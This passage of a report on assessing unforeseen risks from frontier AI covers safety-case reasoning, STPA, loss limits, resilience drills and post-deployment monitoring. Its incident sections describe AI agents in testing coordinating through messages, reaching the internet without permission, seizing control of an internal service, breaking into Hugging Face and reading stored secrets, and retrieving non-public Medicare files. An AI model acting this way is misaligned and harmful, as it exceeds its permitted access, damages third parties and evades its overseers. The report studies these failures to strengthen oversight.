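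Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula of the same form, which they call "chain of confidence" reasoning. They use it to refine an estimate of risk by including the possibility that the safety argument is wrong. It also improves on the four-term sum because it counts a flaw in the argument only in proportion to the chance that the flaw leads to harm, whereas the sum counted any flaw in full towards the chance that the claim was false.

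The formula is correct for any values, but assessors need a way to choose them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used the retraction rate of scientific papers as a rough guide to how often expert arguments are flawed. Retractions include only errors that somebody found, and some are for misconduct, so the rate gives little more than an idea of scale.

The chance of harm if the argument is flawed, P(X | ¬A), is usually harder to estimate. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, because they had treated one form of lithium in the bomb as practically inert. It reacted, and the yield was 15 megatons. Their argument was badly flawed, yet the result was within a factor of three of their estimate because other parts of the physics were right. For an ordinary system, assessors can ask how often similar systems cause harm when nobody has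 made a special argument for their safety, but for a new kind of system they may have nothing to compare it with.

Small changes in these two values affect the overall risk more than any refinement of the calculated risk. If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leads to harm 10% of the time, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the first answer. An assessor of a frontier AI system could defend either pair of values, or neither.

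### Is there a reference class for frontier AI?

A reference class is a group of past cases similar enough to the present one that their record can supply a probability. Estimating how often safety assessments of AI systems miss a serious harm would require a list of past assessments that records what each predicted and what happened afterwards.

Several missed hazards are known. For example, OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from a supposedly isolated test environment, and AISI had a misconfigured router. But nobody has published a count of the assessments that missed nothing, so these cases don't show how often assessments miss hazards.

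Any such count would also cover few assessments. Suppose researchers found five comparable assessments, one of which had missed a serious harm. The estimated rate of missed harms would be 20%, with a standard 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 72%. Including older or weaker models would narrow the interval, but it would also add systems that could not have caused these harms.

Other industries have longer records, but it isn't clear which to use. A frontier model could be classed with software releases, new drugs, early spacecraft or the first reactors, and each comparison would suggest a different miss rate. NASA also flew the same shuttle design for 30 years, so each discovery made later flights safer, whereas AI developers replace their leading models within months. Some lessons carry over, but a new model may also have abilities that the old lessons don't cover.

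Developers could start building their own record by asking experts, before each release, for the probability that within a year the system will contribute to a loss above a set amount through a mechanism missing from its safety case. The experts would not need to describe the mechanism, because investigators could check after a loss whether the safety case had included it. The forecasts could be scored like those on Metaculus, and a panel that gave low probabilities would soon lose credibility if such losses kept happening. Showing that a low estimate was right would take much longer. By the rule of three, 60 system-years without such a loss would still leave a 95% upper confidence limit of 5% a year, and even that assumes that the systems were alike and that investigators had recognised every loss.

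## Can losses be limited without knowing what will cause them?

When nobody can show that a novel harm is unlikely, a developer can try to limit how much damage it could do. If L, the most damage it could do in a year, is well below the threshold of concern, assessors don't need to estimate its probability p, but L must hold even for mechanisms nobody has described.

### Starting from the loss

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas set out in *STPA Handbook* (2018), engineers first list the losses they want to prevent, then the system states that could lead to them. They look for causes only after that. Many other forms of hazard analysis start with a part that fails and trace what happens next.

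*STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* includes an exercise by Thomas about a chemical reactor that uses a toxic catalyst and needs water for cooling. The losses are deaths from toxic exposure and economic loss. The hazards are a release of the toxic chemical and an inability to make the product. In STPA, hazards are dangerous states rather than their causes. Neither list mentions valves, pumps or operators, so both would still be correct if a release happened in a way nobody had foreseen.

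Next, engineers draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and examine every command. Thomas, in *STPA Introduction* (2020), gives four ways a command can be dangerous. The reactor's controller might fail to send cooling water, send it when it shouldn't, send it at the wrong moment, or send it for too short or too long a time. Finally, the engineers work out how each of these could happen. A loss can occur even when every component works properly, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out.

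In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied the method to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. The company is a composite they built from public documents. One of the six losses they list is "loss of human agency or control over internal infrastructure or codebase". One of the eight hazards is that the safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities or how independently it acts. They turn this hazard into a requirement that the safeguards match or exceed those capabilities at all times.

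The agent might weaken the company's security through a series of edits that each look harmless. Even if nobody had described this technique beforehand, the list would already include the loss and the hazard. Carlucci and colleagues also note that code reviewers judge changes one at a time, so they could miss a gradual weakening of security policy.

This lets the analysis include a novel harm but doesn't supply a value for L. A developer that loses control of its codebase might lose a week's work or much more. Carlucci and colleagues count only the developer's losses, and acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes, since a theft of the company's secrets could expose everyone else to uncontrolled spread of the technology. Their requirement is also hard to check, because a company can't confirm that its safeguards match abilities it hasn't discovered.

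STPA may still improve the search for hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried it on an outline of a control argument and concluded that it could identify causes that less structured methods may miss. Finding more causes would lower P(U), the chance that the argument fails in a way nobody has recorded, but would not show how much of that chance remained.

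### Hazards in recent AI safety cases

Researchers at the University of York, from the older tradition of safety engineering, have criticised AI safety cases for neglecting this kind of analysis. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the cyberattack template offers evidence for its claim of "no risk" from novel attacks but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim. They want developers to identify hazardous events first, then reduce the likelihood or severity of each, and name a person responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

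The two hazardous events in their own example are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and a model that hides its true aims, both dangers that people have already named. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, allow more for unforeseen hazards. They ask developers to argue that a system will stay safe outside its intended operating conditions as well as within them. They also want a separate argument for confidence that the developers have identified every hazardous scenario. That argument is based on how people generated, reviewed and updated the list, so it again gives evidence about the search rather than about what the search missed.

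Habli and colleagues recommend making sure that a model doesn't show worrying abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, in any setting. They also recommend assessing the risk from these abilities once it is known where the model will be used. A developer can take these steps only for abilities that somebody has thought to look for.

Feakins and colleagues also note that the calculation cannot show a reduction in risk when nobody can put a limit on severity. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity appears infinite, and so does the product of likelihood and severity, even after the likelihood is reduced a thousandfold. They replace the calculation with a judgement about whether further precautions would take effort grossly disproportionate to what they would achieve.

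### The billion-dollar claim

Barrett and colleagues included a limit on losses in their hypothetical safety case. The evidence is that no past novel attack caused a loss of more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection. The argument then moves to the claim that a novel attack enabled by AI will not do more than $1 billion of harm over seven days. Assurance 2.0 calls this kind of step a substitution, because it replaces a measurable claim with a more useful one. A side-claim has to justify the substitution, usually by citing a theory.

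The evidence itself is open to challenge. In June 2017, attackers hid destructive software called NotPetya in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread around the world within hours, and the White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. A defender of the claim could reply that NotPetya wasn't novel because it used a flaw that was already public, or that much of the loss came after the first week. Either reply might be right, but the limit would then depend on how people defined "novel" and divided up the costs.

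The two claims also cover different periods. The seven days in the evidence begin when somebody detects the attack, but the seven days allowed for taking the AI system offline include the time needed for detection. Harm done before detection therefore counts only in the second claim.

Even a correct record of past attacks would set only a weak limit on future losses. Suppose there have been 50 novel attacks and the worst cost $900 million in its week. If later attacks come from the same conditions, the next one has a 1 in 51 chance of costing more than that. If AI leads to 50 more, there is an even chance that at least one of them will.

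How far a new record loss would exceed the old one depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly larger losses become rarer. With a thin tail, such as an exponential distribution with an average loss of $200 million, 50 attacks would typically produce a largest loss of about $900 million. Losses that broke this record would average $1.1 billion, and a loss ten times the record would be practically impossible.

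Studies of cyber losses have often found heavy tails instead. In a common model, the Pareto distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

where m is the smallest loss in the model and α sets how fast the tail thins out. If a loss breaks the record, the chance that it is at least k times the record is k^(−α). With α at 1.5, about 3% of record-breaking losses would be ten times the old record or more, and the average would be three times the record, or $2.7 billion. With α at 1.1, the average would be eleven times the record, or $9.9 billion. At 1 or below, the model has no finite average. Real losses must stop somewhere, since there is only so much to lose, but the largest past loss doesn't show where.

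All this assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones, which is doubtful when AI changes how people carry them out. Perhaps past losses stayed below $1 billion because few people had the skill to attack many targets at once. An AI system that supplied this skill would remove that limit, and past losses would no longer be a reliable guide to future ones. But if losses stayed low because banks delay large transfers, AI might make no difference. The theory behind the substitution would have to identify what limited past losses and show that AI leaves it in place.

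Barrett and colleagues mention a more modest claim, that the probability of harm above some number of dollars or lives is no more than a stated percentage. This would be easier to believe than an absolute maximum, but it requires estimating a probability, which the limit on losses was supposed to avoid.

### Limits built into the system

A developer can instead create a limit. Suppose a company lets an AI assistant pay refunds from a bank account that holds $50,000 for the whole year, and the bank refuses any payment the account can't cover. The assistant might have a bug, or someone might trick it in a way nobody has invented yet, but the company still couldn't lose more than $50,000 in refunds. If the threshold of concern were $1 million a year, the doubt would pass even at p = 1.

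The limit covers only money that leaves through that account. If the assistant can also read customers' medical records, L has to include the cost of a leak, which the bank can't prevent. So engineers still have to list everything the system can reach, though not every way it could cause harm. They can check much of that list by examining accounts, passwords and network connections. They may get it wrong, as OpenAI did with the test environment from which its models reached Hugging Face. A limit is more trustworthy when another organisation enforces it on equipment the AI system can't alter.

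Training a system to avoid large losses is a weaker safeguard than blocking them. Habli and colleagues describe a system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden large change in dose can seriously harm a patient. The system recommended such a change in 35% of cases, while doctors treating the same patients made one in 3%. After its developers retrained it to avoid these changes, it still recommended them in 8% of cases. A separate program that blocked every large change would reduce this to zero if it worked. But it would also block changes like those the doctors made, some of which the patients may have needed.

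Restricting access limits losses best when harm grows with the number of users. If 1,000 customers can each claim at most $50 in refunds, the total can't exceed $50,000. But a single user may be able to carry out a cyberattack, so cutting the number of users from a million to a thousand could make an attack less likely without making it any less severe.

Developers can also make actions reversible, for example by holding each payment for two days so that staff can cancel it. This limits the loss only if somebody notices the problem in time. Some actions also become harder to undo as their effects spread. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* considers a fictional robot manufacturer that uses an AI coding agent. One of the paper's challenges to the claim that the company can take the agent down concerns the agent's code in products already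 shipped, which would stay in customers' robots after the agent was switched off.

These limits all depend on knowing what the system will be used for. The company that pays refunds can cap an account, but the developer of the underlying model may have thousands of such customers and can't set a dollar limit on what all of them might lose.

### Design basis events

Nuclear engineers can't list every flood or crash that might hit a reactor. Instead, they choose the worst credible event of each type, such as the largest credible tsunami, and design the plant to withstand it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that engineers use these "design basis events" to bound an infinite set of possibilities. A plant that can survive the largest tsunami should also survive smaller ones, so engineers don't have to predict which will occur. They usually add a safety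 margin by building for somewhat more than the worst credible event, in case they have underestimated it.

The largest wave is the highest one, but it is much less clear what the largest cyberattack would be, because an attack that steals little money may do great damage to hospitals. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that it may be difficult to find a set of events that adequately covers the uses of AI.

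Some protection doesn't depend on the cause. Operators can judge the state of a reactor core from a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow. A protection system can shut the reactor down when any of them leaves its safe range, whatever the reason. A monitor on a drone can block an AI component's commands to change direction abruptly. Bloomfield and Rushby call such devices guards, and recommend defence in depth in case one guard fails. But a guard has to measure something that changes before the harm occurs, and a novel harm might leave every measurement normal.

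The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had several layers of protection. Its operator had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that struck in March 2011 reached about 14 metres at the site. The reactors had shut down after the earthquake but still needed cooling. The water disabled nearly all the emergency generators or the electrical equipment that connected them to the pumps, and three reactors melted down. The extra generators had added little protection because the same flood could reach almost all of them.

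### Preparing for an unspecified cause

A year later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare for events beyond their design basis. Each plant must be able to keep its fuel cool and its containment intact after losing all normal and emergency alternating-current power and its usual access to cooling water, at every reactor on the site at once. The order does not specify what would cause these losses. Plants begin with permanently installed equipment such as batteries, then bring in portable pumps and generators stored on the site. Further equipment comes from national depots in Memphis and Phoenix, with delivery planned within 24 hours.

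Engineers need to know what the plant will lack and how long it can manage without it, but they no longer need to predict what will cut the power. They still have to consider causes when deciding where to store the portable equipment, since a flood that disabled the plant might also destroy the pumps.

There is some evidence that this approach can work. The tsunami also flooded Fukushima Daini, a plant about 12 kilometres from Daiichi, and disabled most of its cooling. Workers laid about 9 kilometres of heavy cable in little more than a day, connected replacement motors and mobile generators, and prevented a meltdown. However, one outside power line had survived, which gave them time that the workers at Daiichi did not have. American plants have held drills and the commission has inspected their equipment, but no plant has had to use the full strategy in a real disaster. There is therefore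 little evidence of how often people would succeed in restoring cooling after an unexpected event.

### Arguing from resilience

Barrett and colleagues suggest a similar approach for novel harms from AI. They propose emphasizing resilience more, meaning the capacity to maintain essential functions or restore them after a disturbance, and arguing that it will be sufficient. They leave that argument for others to develop.

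Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish resilience to design basis events from resilience to everything beyond them, including events that nobody has imagined. They regard the second kind as much harder to achieve. It may require spare resources and a mixture of different equipment, which can make the system more expensive and worse at handling ordinary faults. They also describe four system states: working normally, in error, stopped in a safe or low-loss condition, and failed with a loss. Designers can try to return the system to normal from any of the last three.

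A resilience argument needs a claim that somebody could prove wrong. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to maintain the software for its card payments. It might claim the following:

*If card payments stop, whatever the cause, the bank will restore 95% of normal capacity within 24 hours, lose no more than ten minutes of transactions, and keep payments running for at least the next 30 days.*

The last condition is necessary because restoring a system from a backup may also restore the flaw that made it fail. If nobody understands the attack, the attacker can soon repeat it.

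This claim sets a limit on L. If an hour without card payments costs $200,000, a full day costs $4.8 million. In the worst case, payments could fail every 31 days, or 12 times a year, costing $57.6 million in total. A large bank with a threshold of $200 million could accept this without estimating the likelihood of a novel attack. A bank with a threshold of $1 million would need a much faster recovery, or would still have to show that p was well below 2%.

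To support the claim, the bank would need backups that the AI agent can't reach or change, and proof that its staff can rebuild the service from them on clean machines. Outside examiners should test this with drills, choosing what to disable without telling the staff in advance. They might remove every server, cancel every password or send the three most experienced engineers home. The bank would also need to compare the restored accounts with independent records, since a service running on corrupted balances hasn't recovered. To support the 30-day condition, the examiners should repeat the attack after the service returns.

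After twenty successful drills, the 95% upper limit on the chance that the next one will fail would still be about 14%, and that figure applies to a real event only if the drills are as demanding. If recovery fails, the limit of $57.6 million no longer applies, so assessors have to consider that possibility separately. It is easier to investigate than a novel attack because the bank can practise recovery as often as it likes.

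### What recovery cannot cover

The bank's claim covers lost service, which the bank can restore, but other losses are permanent. The bank can't make customer records secret again once thieves have copied them. Bloomfield and Rushby give the loss of secret information as an example of irreversible harm, and deaths are another. Developers would have to prevent these losses or limit them in advance, for instance by denying the AI agent access to the records.

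Backups can also fail for the same reason as the system they protect. The shipping company Maersk had about 150 servers around the world that each held a copy of the directory controlling access to its network, so any one could replace the others. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. With that copy, Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, while its staff handled most of the normal cargo by hand. The recovery depended on the chance power cut and took ten times as long as the bank's claim allows.

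Relying on recovery is also difficult because the people who would need to recover usually don't write the safety case. A bank can run drills on its own payments, but the developer of the AI model can't order drills at every bank, hospital and power company that an attacker might choose. Those organisations may not even use the model. The developer could collect evidence from some of them, or limit its claim to customers who have passed a recovery test, but an argument that society will cope would depend mostly on other people's preparations.

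Finally, no bank can recover from every disturbance. If the whole region loses electricity for a month, card payments will not return within 24 hours. The claim must therefore specify the largest disturbance it covers, for example that the bank loses every computer it owns but still has power, telephone lines, two-thirds of its staff and a supplier of new machines. This still improves on listing attacks, because the bank can count what it needs for recovery without knowing how it might lose the rest. But a novel attack could strike many organisations at once. If fifty banks fail in the same week, they will compete for the same replacement servers and specialists, and a drill at one bank can't show how long the last bank would wait.

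## How much does monitoring after deployment settle?

Recovery begins only when somebody notices that something is wrong. Monitoring can help people notice sooner, even when nobody predicted the harm. How much this reduces the loss depends on what the monitoring is designed to detect and what people do after an alarm.

### Signatures, anomalies and losses

A signature is a trace of a known kind of harm, such as a malicious file or a request that resembles past misuse. Monitors that look for signatures raise few false alarms because signatures seldom appear in ordinary use. But a new way of causing harm has no signature yet, so these monitors will miss it unless the attacker also does something that matches a known signature.

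An anomaly monitor raises an alarm when activity differs from normal, so it can catch a mechanism of harm that nobody has described. One did so in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted unusual security signals from everyday noise, and several of the signals together exposed the intrusion. Anomaly monitors are limited because most unusual activity is harmless and a patient attacker can stay close to normal.

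Monitoring can also detect the harm itself, such as missing money or a service that stops working. This works without a theory of the cause, but some harm has to happen first, and somebody has to be measuring the right thing. On July 4, AI agents overloaded an internal OpenAI service until it stopped working. OpenAI's staff investigated the next day and discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of the service. The agents had held that control for more than a week.

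### False alarms and delay

Suppose an assistant handles a million sessions a day, and one attacker uses it once a day for a novel attack (all figures invented). An anomaly monitor has a 90% chance of flagging the attacker's session, but it also flags 1% of ordinary sessions, or about 10,000 a day. If reviewers can read 500 randomly chosen alarms a day, their chance of finding the attack each day is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. On average, they will take about 22 days to find it.

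The developer now makes the monitor less sensitive, so that it flags only 0.01% of ordinary sessions and 30% of the attacker's. The average delay falls to 3.3 days, despite the lower sensitivity, because reviewers can read all 100 or so alarms. But the monitor misses 70% of attacks on the first day, and about 4% are still running undetected after nine days.

The calculation of these delays treats each day as an independent chance of detection. But an attack that looks normal one day will probably look normal the next, so some attacks would last much longer than calculated.

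### Safety cases that change with operating data

Developers usually finish a safety case before the system enters service, and it may then go out of date. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which engineers continually check against operating data and revise when the data contradict a claim. To know when to revise, they can monitor each important claim with a safety performance indicator, which is a measurement with a limit set in advance.

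Goemans and colleagues included a simple version of post-deployment monitoring in their safety case template for cyberattacks. They suggest that developers get help with monitoring from government agencies and from groups in which companies share reports of attacks. A policy document attached to the case describes how to revise the case when circumstances change.

For the version of the template with deadlines, which Barrett and colleagues wrote, a developer might choose indicators like these:

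| Claim | Indicator | Revise the case if |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors detect every novel attack within a day | Age of each attack when found | Any attack is more than a day old |
| The developer's monitoring is adequate | Who noticed each attack first | An outsider did |
| Staff can take the system offline within a day | Time taken in unannounced drills | Any drill takes longer |

Developers could respond to a bad reading by weakening the claim. If they changed "within a day" to "within 60 days", the case would match the data again, but the system would be no safer. Each revision therefore needs a new assessment of the risk and a new decision about whether to keep the system running.

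Indicators also track only claims that somebody has written down. Developers can learn something about unrecorded problems by counting the incidents whose mechanism is missing from the safety case. Each one is direct evidence that the case had a gap, and several in a year would suggest that P(U), the chance that the argument fails in a way nobody has recorded, is too large to ignore.

### Loss before shutdown

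If a system causes harm at a steady rate r until somebody turns it off, the total loss is

L = r × (detection time + decision time + shutdown time)

In the hypothetical safety case, detection takes one day, revising the case takes five, and shutdown takes one. The same case claims that a novel attack will do no more than $1 billion of harm in seven days, which is an average of about $143 million a day. If harm continues at that rate, slower detection has the following effect:

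| Detection | Decision | Shutdown | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 days | 1 day | 7 days | $1.0 billion |
| 9 days | 5 days | 1 day | 15 days | $2.1 billion |
| 60 days | 5 days | 1 day | 66 days | $9.4 billion |

When detection takes one day, most of the loss occurs while people revise the safety case. Cutting that step from five days to one would reduce the total loss by 57%. When detection takes 60 days, the same cut would reduce the loss by only 6%, so the developer should improve the monitors first.

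The developer could also turn the system off as soon as an alarm looks serious, and revise the case afterwards. This would cut the total from seven days to two, but false alarms would then interrupt the service. If each day offline costs F, and the alarm has a probability π of being real, pausing is worthwhile when

π × r > F

With r at $143 million and F at $20 million, the developer should pause if the alarm has more than a 14% chance of being real. But the developer bears most of F and other people bear most of r, so a developer that counted only its own losses might not pause until it was nearly certain the alarm was real. Goemans and colleagues list this incentive to delay as a defeater and want a full safety case to explain how the developer will counter it.

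### Harm that does not follow the formula

Harm may accelerate over time. Suppose an attack does $1 million of damage on its first day and twice as much each day after. Unless it runs out of targets, the total will reach $127 million after seven days and $32.8 billion after 15. Doubling the response time would then far more than double the loss.

Some harm, such as a thief copying a database in an hour, is done before anyone could respond. Harm can also be delayed. If an attacker plants a flaw that takes effect in six months, monitoring for losses will detect nothing until then, although the best time to act is as soon as the flaw is planted.

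Harm can also continue after shutdown, for instance when an attacker keeps using stolen passwords. A more complete formula is

L = S + r × T + A

where S is the sudden loss, T is the total response time and A is the loss after shutdown. Faster monitoring reduces r × T. It may also reduce A if it leaves the attacker less time to steal passwords or plant flaws, but it has little effect on S. For systems whose developers publish the weights, A may be the largest term, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that such systems need more foresight before release.

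### The attack on Hugging Face

Two incidents in 2026 show how long detection and response can take. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to cybersecurity tests. The main dates, from the two companies' own reports, are:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | After an alert, OpenAI's staff trace odd activity to the agents and let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI discovers that agents control an internal service and takes it offline |
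| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

Hugging Face wrote on July 16 that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and that week began on July 13. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it cut off the agents' access on July 13. Its monitoring therefore took about two days to detect an attack of a kind it had never handled. The intrusion happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

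OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise that its own agents were involved. On July 17, the day after the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By the time it recognised its agents' involvement, the attack had been over for a week, so OpenAI's shutdown did not reduce the harm at Hugging Face.

The delay is longer if measured from the first warning. In late May, nearly eight weeks before July 20, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. The alert on June 27 came 23 days before July 20. The responders correctly identified the source that day but advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is now drawing up a list of behaviours that staff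 must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

Even after the alert on July 19, staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. During that time the agents read 956 passwords and other secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the model family by July 23, then found another copy and stopped it on July 29. Shutdown therefore took from a few hours to ten days, depending on what it had to include. A safety case that includes a commitment to shut down within a day should specify whether this means one task, one model or every copy.

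Investigation can take time too. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to examine. The commercial AI models it tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to a model with published weights, run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

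OpenAI also asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only events from July 7 to 13. Their review therefore could not settle whether staff should have stopped the tests in June.

### The Medicare files

The other incident began on June 18 (early on June 19 in Australia). An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reached non-public files in a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent retrieved aggregate statistics and internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen anyone's medical records.

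OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed old tests after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails released by the Australian government, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, 55 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on September 10. OpenAI attributed the further 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

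The agency then took almost 36 hours to notice the email and did not confirm the weakness until September 15. OpenAI had written to a public address for security tips, which staff checked once a day and which also received hoaxes (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). False alarms can therefore delay the people who receive a warning as well as those who send it.

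The month of checking did not settle the facts. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its later public statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Assessors should therefore treat an early estimate of severity as provisional, even when they know exactly when the event happened.

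The comparison with the seven-day budget is imperfect because neither incident involved a released product, and the models in both ran without some of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI later ran its product monitor on records from the Hugging Face incident and found that the monitor would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but OpenAI's technical report gives no figure for how many harmless actions the monitor would flag, and someone would still have had to act on the flags.

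Some evidence also suggests improvement. After adding real-time monitoring to its tests, OpenAI alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to The News' *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. If the 48 hours began when OpenAI discovered the hack, they don't measure how quickly it detected the hack.

### Unforeseen, or poorly watched?

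Hugging Face said the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, while OpenAI (2026) called it unprecedented. Both can be right. People had predicted that AI agents would attack computers on their own, but OpenAI had not expected agents in separate tests to coordinate, and the agents used previously unknown weaknesses.

By July 5, though, OpenAI's staff had seen agents exchange messages, reach the internet and take over an internal service. They fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests two days later. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand why the messages mattered. From then on, the danger was largely foreseen but poorly monitored. The same is true of the Medicare incident. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that the breaches were "not super sophisticated" (The Straits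 Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026), and AI developers have long known that models look for unintended ways to complete a task.

If a developer can take weeks to recognise a predicted danger, it needs very strong evidence to claim that it will detect unpredicted ones within a day. Hugging Face's faster detection is more encouraging evidence for anomaly monitoring. But the agents there carried out thousands of actions in a few days, and a slower attacker would have been harder to distinguish from normal activity.

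### The incidents nobody finds

With enough incidents, developers could measure the distribution of detection times and report, for example, that they found half of the incidents within nine days. Two incidents are far too few, but the record is growing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing its tests back to November 2025, and that Anthropic and Meta have said their models also hacked real systems during testing. Mandatory reporting would add more incidents to the record.

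A monitoring record can include only incidents that somebody eventually found. Suppose a developer has found 20 attacks, 18 of them within seven days, and reports that its monitors catch 90% of attacks within that time. That is correct if there were no other attacks. With the same record, the true rate would be 45% if another 20 attacks remain undiscovered, and 9% if another 180 do.

A recent record also omits many of the attacks that take longest to discover. Suppose attacks occur evenly throughout a year. Half take an average of ten days to find and half take an average of 400, and within each kind the chance of discovery is the same on every day that an attack remains hidden. At the end of the year, the developer will have found about two-thirds of the attacks, after an average of 34 days. The average for all the attacks, including those not yet found, is 205 days.

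What people find depends partly on what they have learned to look for. OpenAI searched its old tests for behaviour like that in the Hugging Face attack, so its discoveries will tend to resemble that attack. Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. This is useful evidence about similar breaches but much weaker evidence about other kinds.

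Developers can estimate how much their monitors miss by staging harmless attacks without warning the people who watch for them. If the monitors find 30 of 40 staged attacks, their detection rate is 75%. A developer that has found 12 real attacks could then estimate that there were 16 in total, four of them still hidden. OpenAI similarly recommends using AI agents to keep testing whether an organisation's defences still hold. The 75% rate applies to real attacks only if they are as easy to find as the staged ones. Planners can stage only attacks they have thought of, so the rate is probably lower for novel ones.

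## What do AI laws and company frameworks require for unidentified risks?

A developer has to decide whether to release its system even if it doesn't know how many incidents its monitors miss. AI laws, voluntary codes and the developer's own policies govern parts of that decision. They differ on whether developers must search for unlisted risks, whether they must state the risk that remains, who accepts that risk, and what happens if nobody can estimate it.

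### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are roughly risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act does not make clear what this means in practice. Independent experts therefore wrote a more detailed code of practice, which companies can sign as one way to comply. The code's part on severe risks appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Its chairs assumed when drafting it that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

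Before putting a model on the market, a signatory to the code must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the process. It must always consider cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation, and it must also look for other risks. In METR's (2025) example of a company framework based on the code, developers search for further risks specific to each model and run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

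Signatories must then estimate each risk they have identified. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the estimate can be in numbers or words, so "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high" would be enough. Signatories compare the estimate with criteria they set in advance. They must also leave a safety margin for tests that understate what a model can do, abilities that improve after the assessment, and safeguards that people find ways around.

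The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) quotes a measure requiring signatories to base "go/no-go decisions" on whether the risks are acceptable. Signatories must also assign responsibility for managing and overseeing each risk. But CSET explains that the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable.

If nobody finds a hazard in the first step, the company does not estimate its risk or set an acceptance criterion for it, and the safety margin covers it only by accident. The company may still find the hazard later, because it must monitor the model after release and repeat the assessment when circumstances change.

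The code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks where the scientific data do "not yet permit a complete assessment", but only to say that companies should consider trends in adoption and research when they look for risks. In practice, a company can nearly always reach a conclusion about whether a risk is acceptable, because it sets its own criteria and may express its estimates in words. A strict reader could still argue that a company with no way to assess a risk can't call it acceptable, and so can't release the model.

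### American rules

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses unknown risks more directly in its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. Under the framework, organisations should regularly look for "existing, unanticipated, and emergent" risks and have procedures to respond to and recover from "a previously unknown risk when it is identified". These procedures begin only after someone has discovered the risk.

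Under NIST's framework, organisations should document the risks that remain for buyers and users. They should also document which risks they can't measure, and consider other ways to track them. Executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. NIST doesn't set a tolerable level of risk, but it advises organisations to safely stop development and deployment where catastrophic risks are present.

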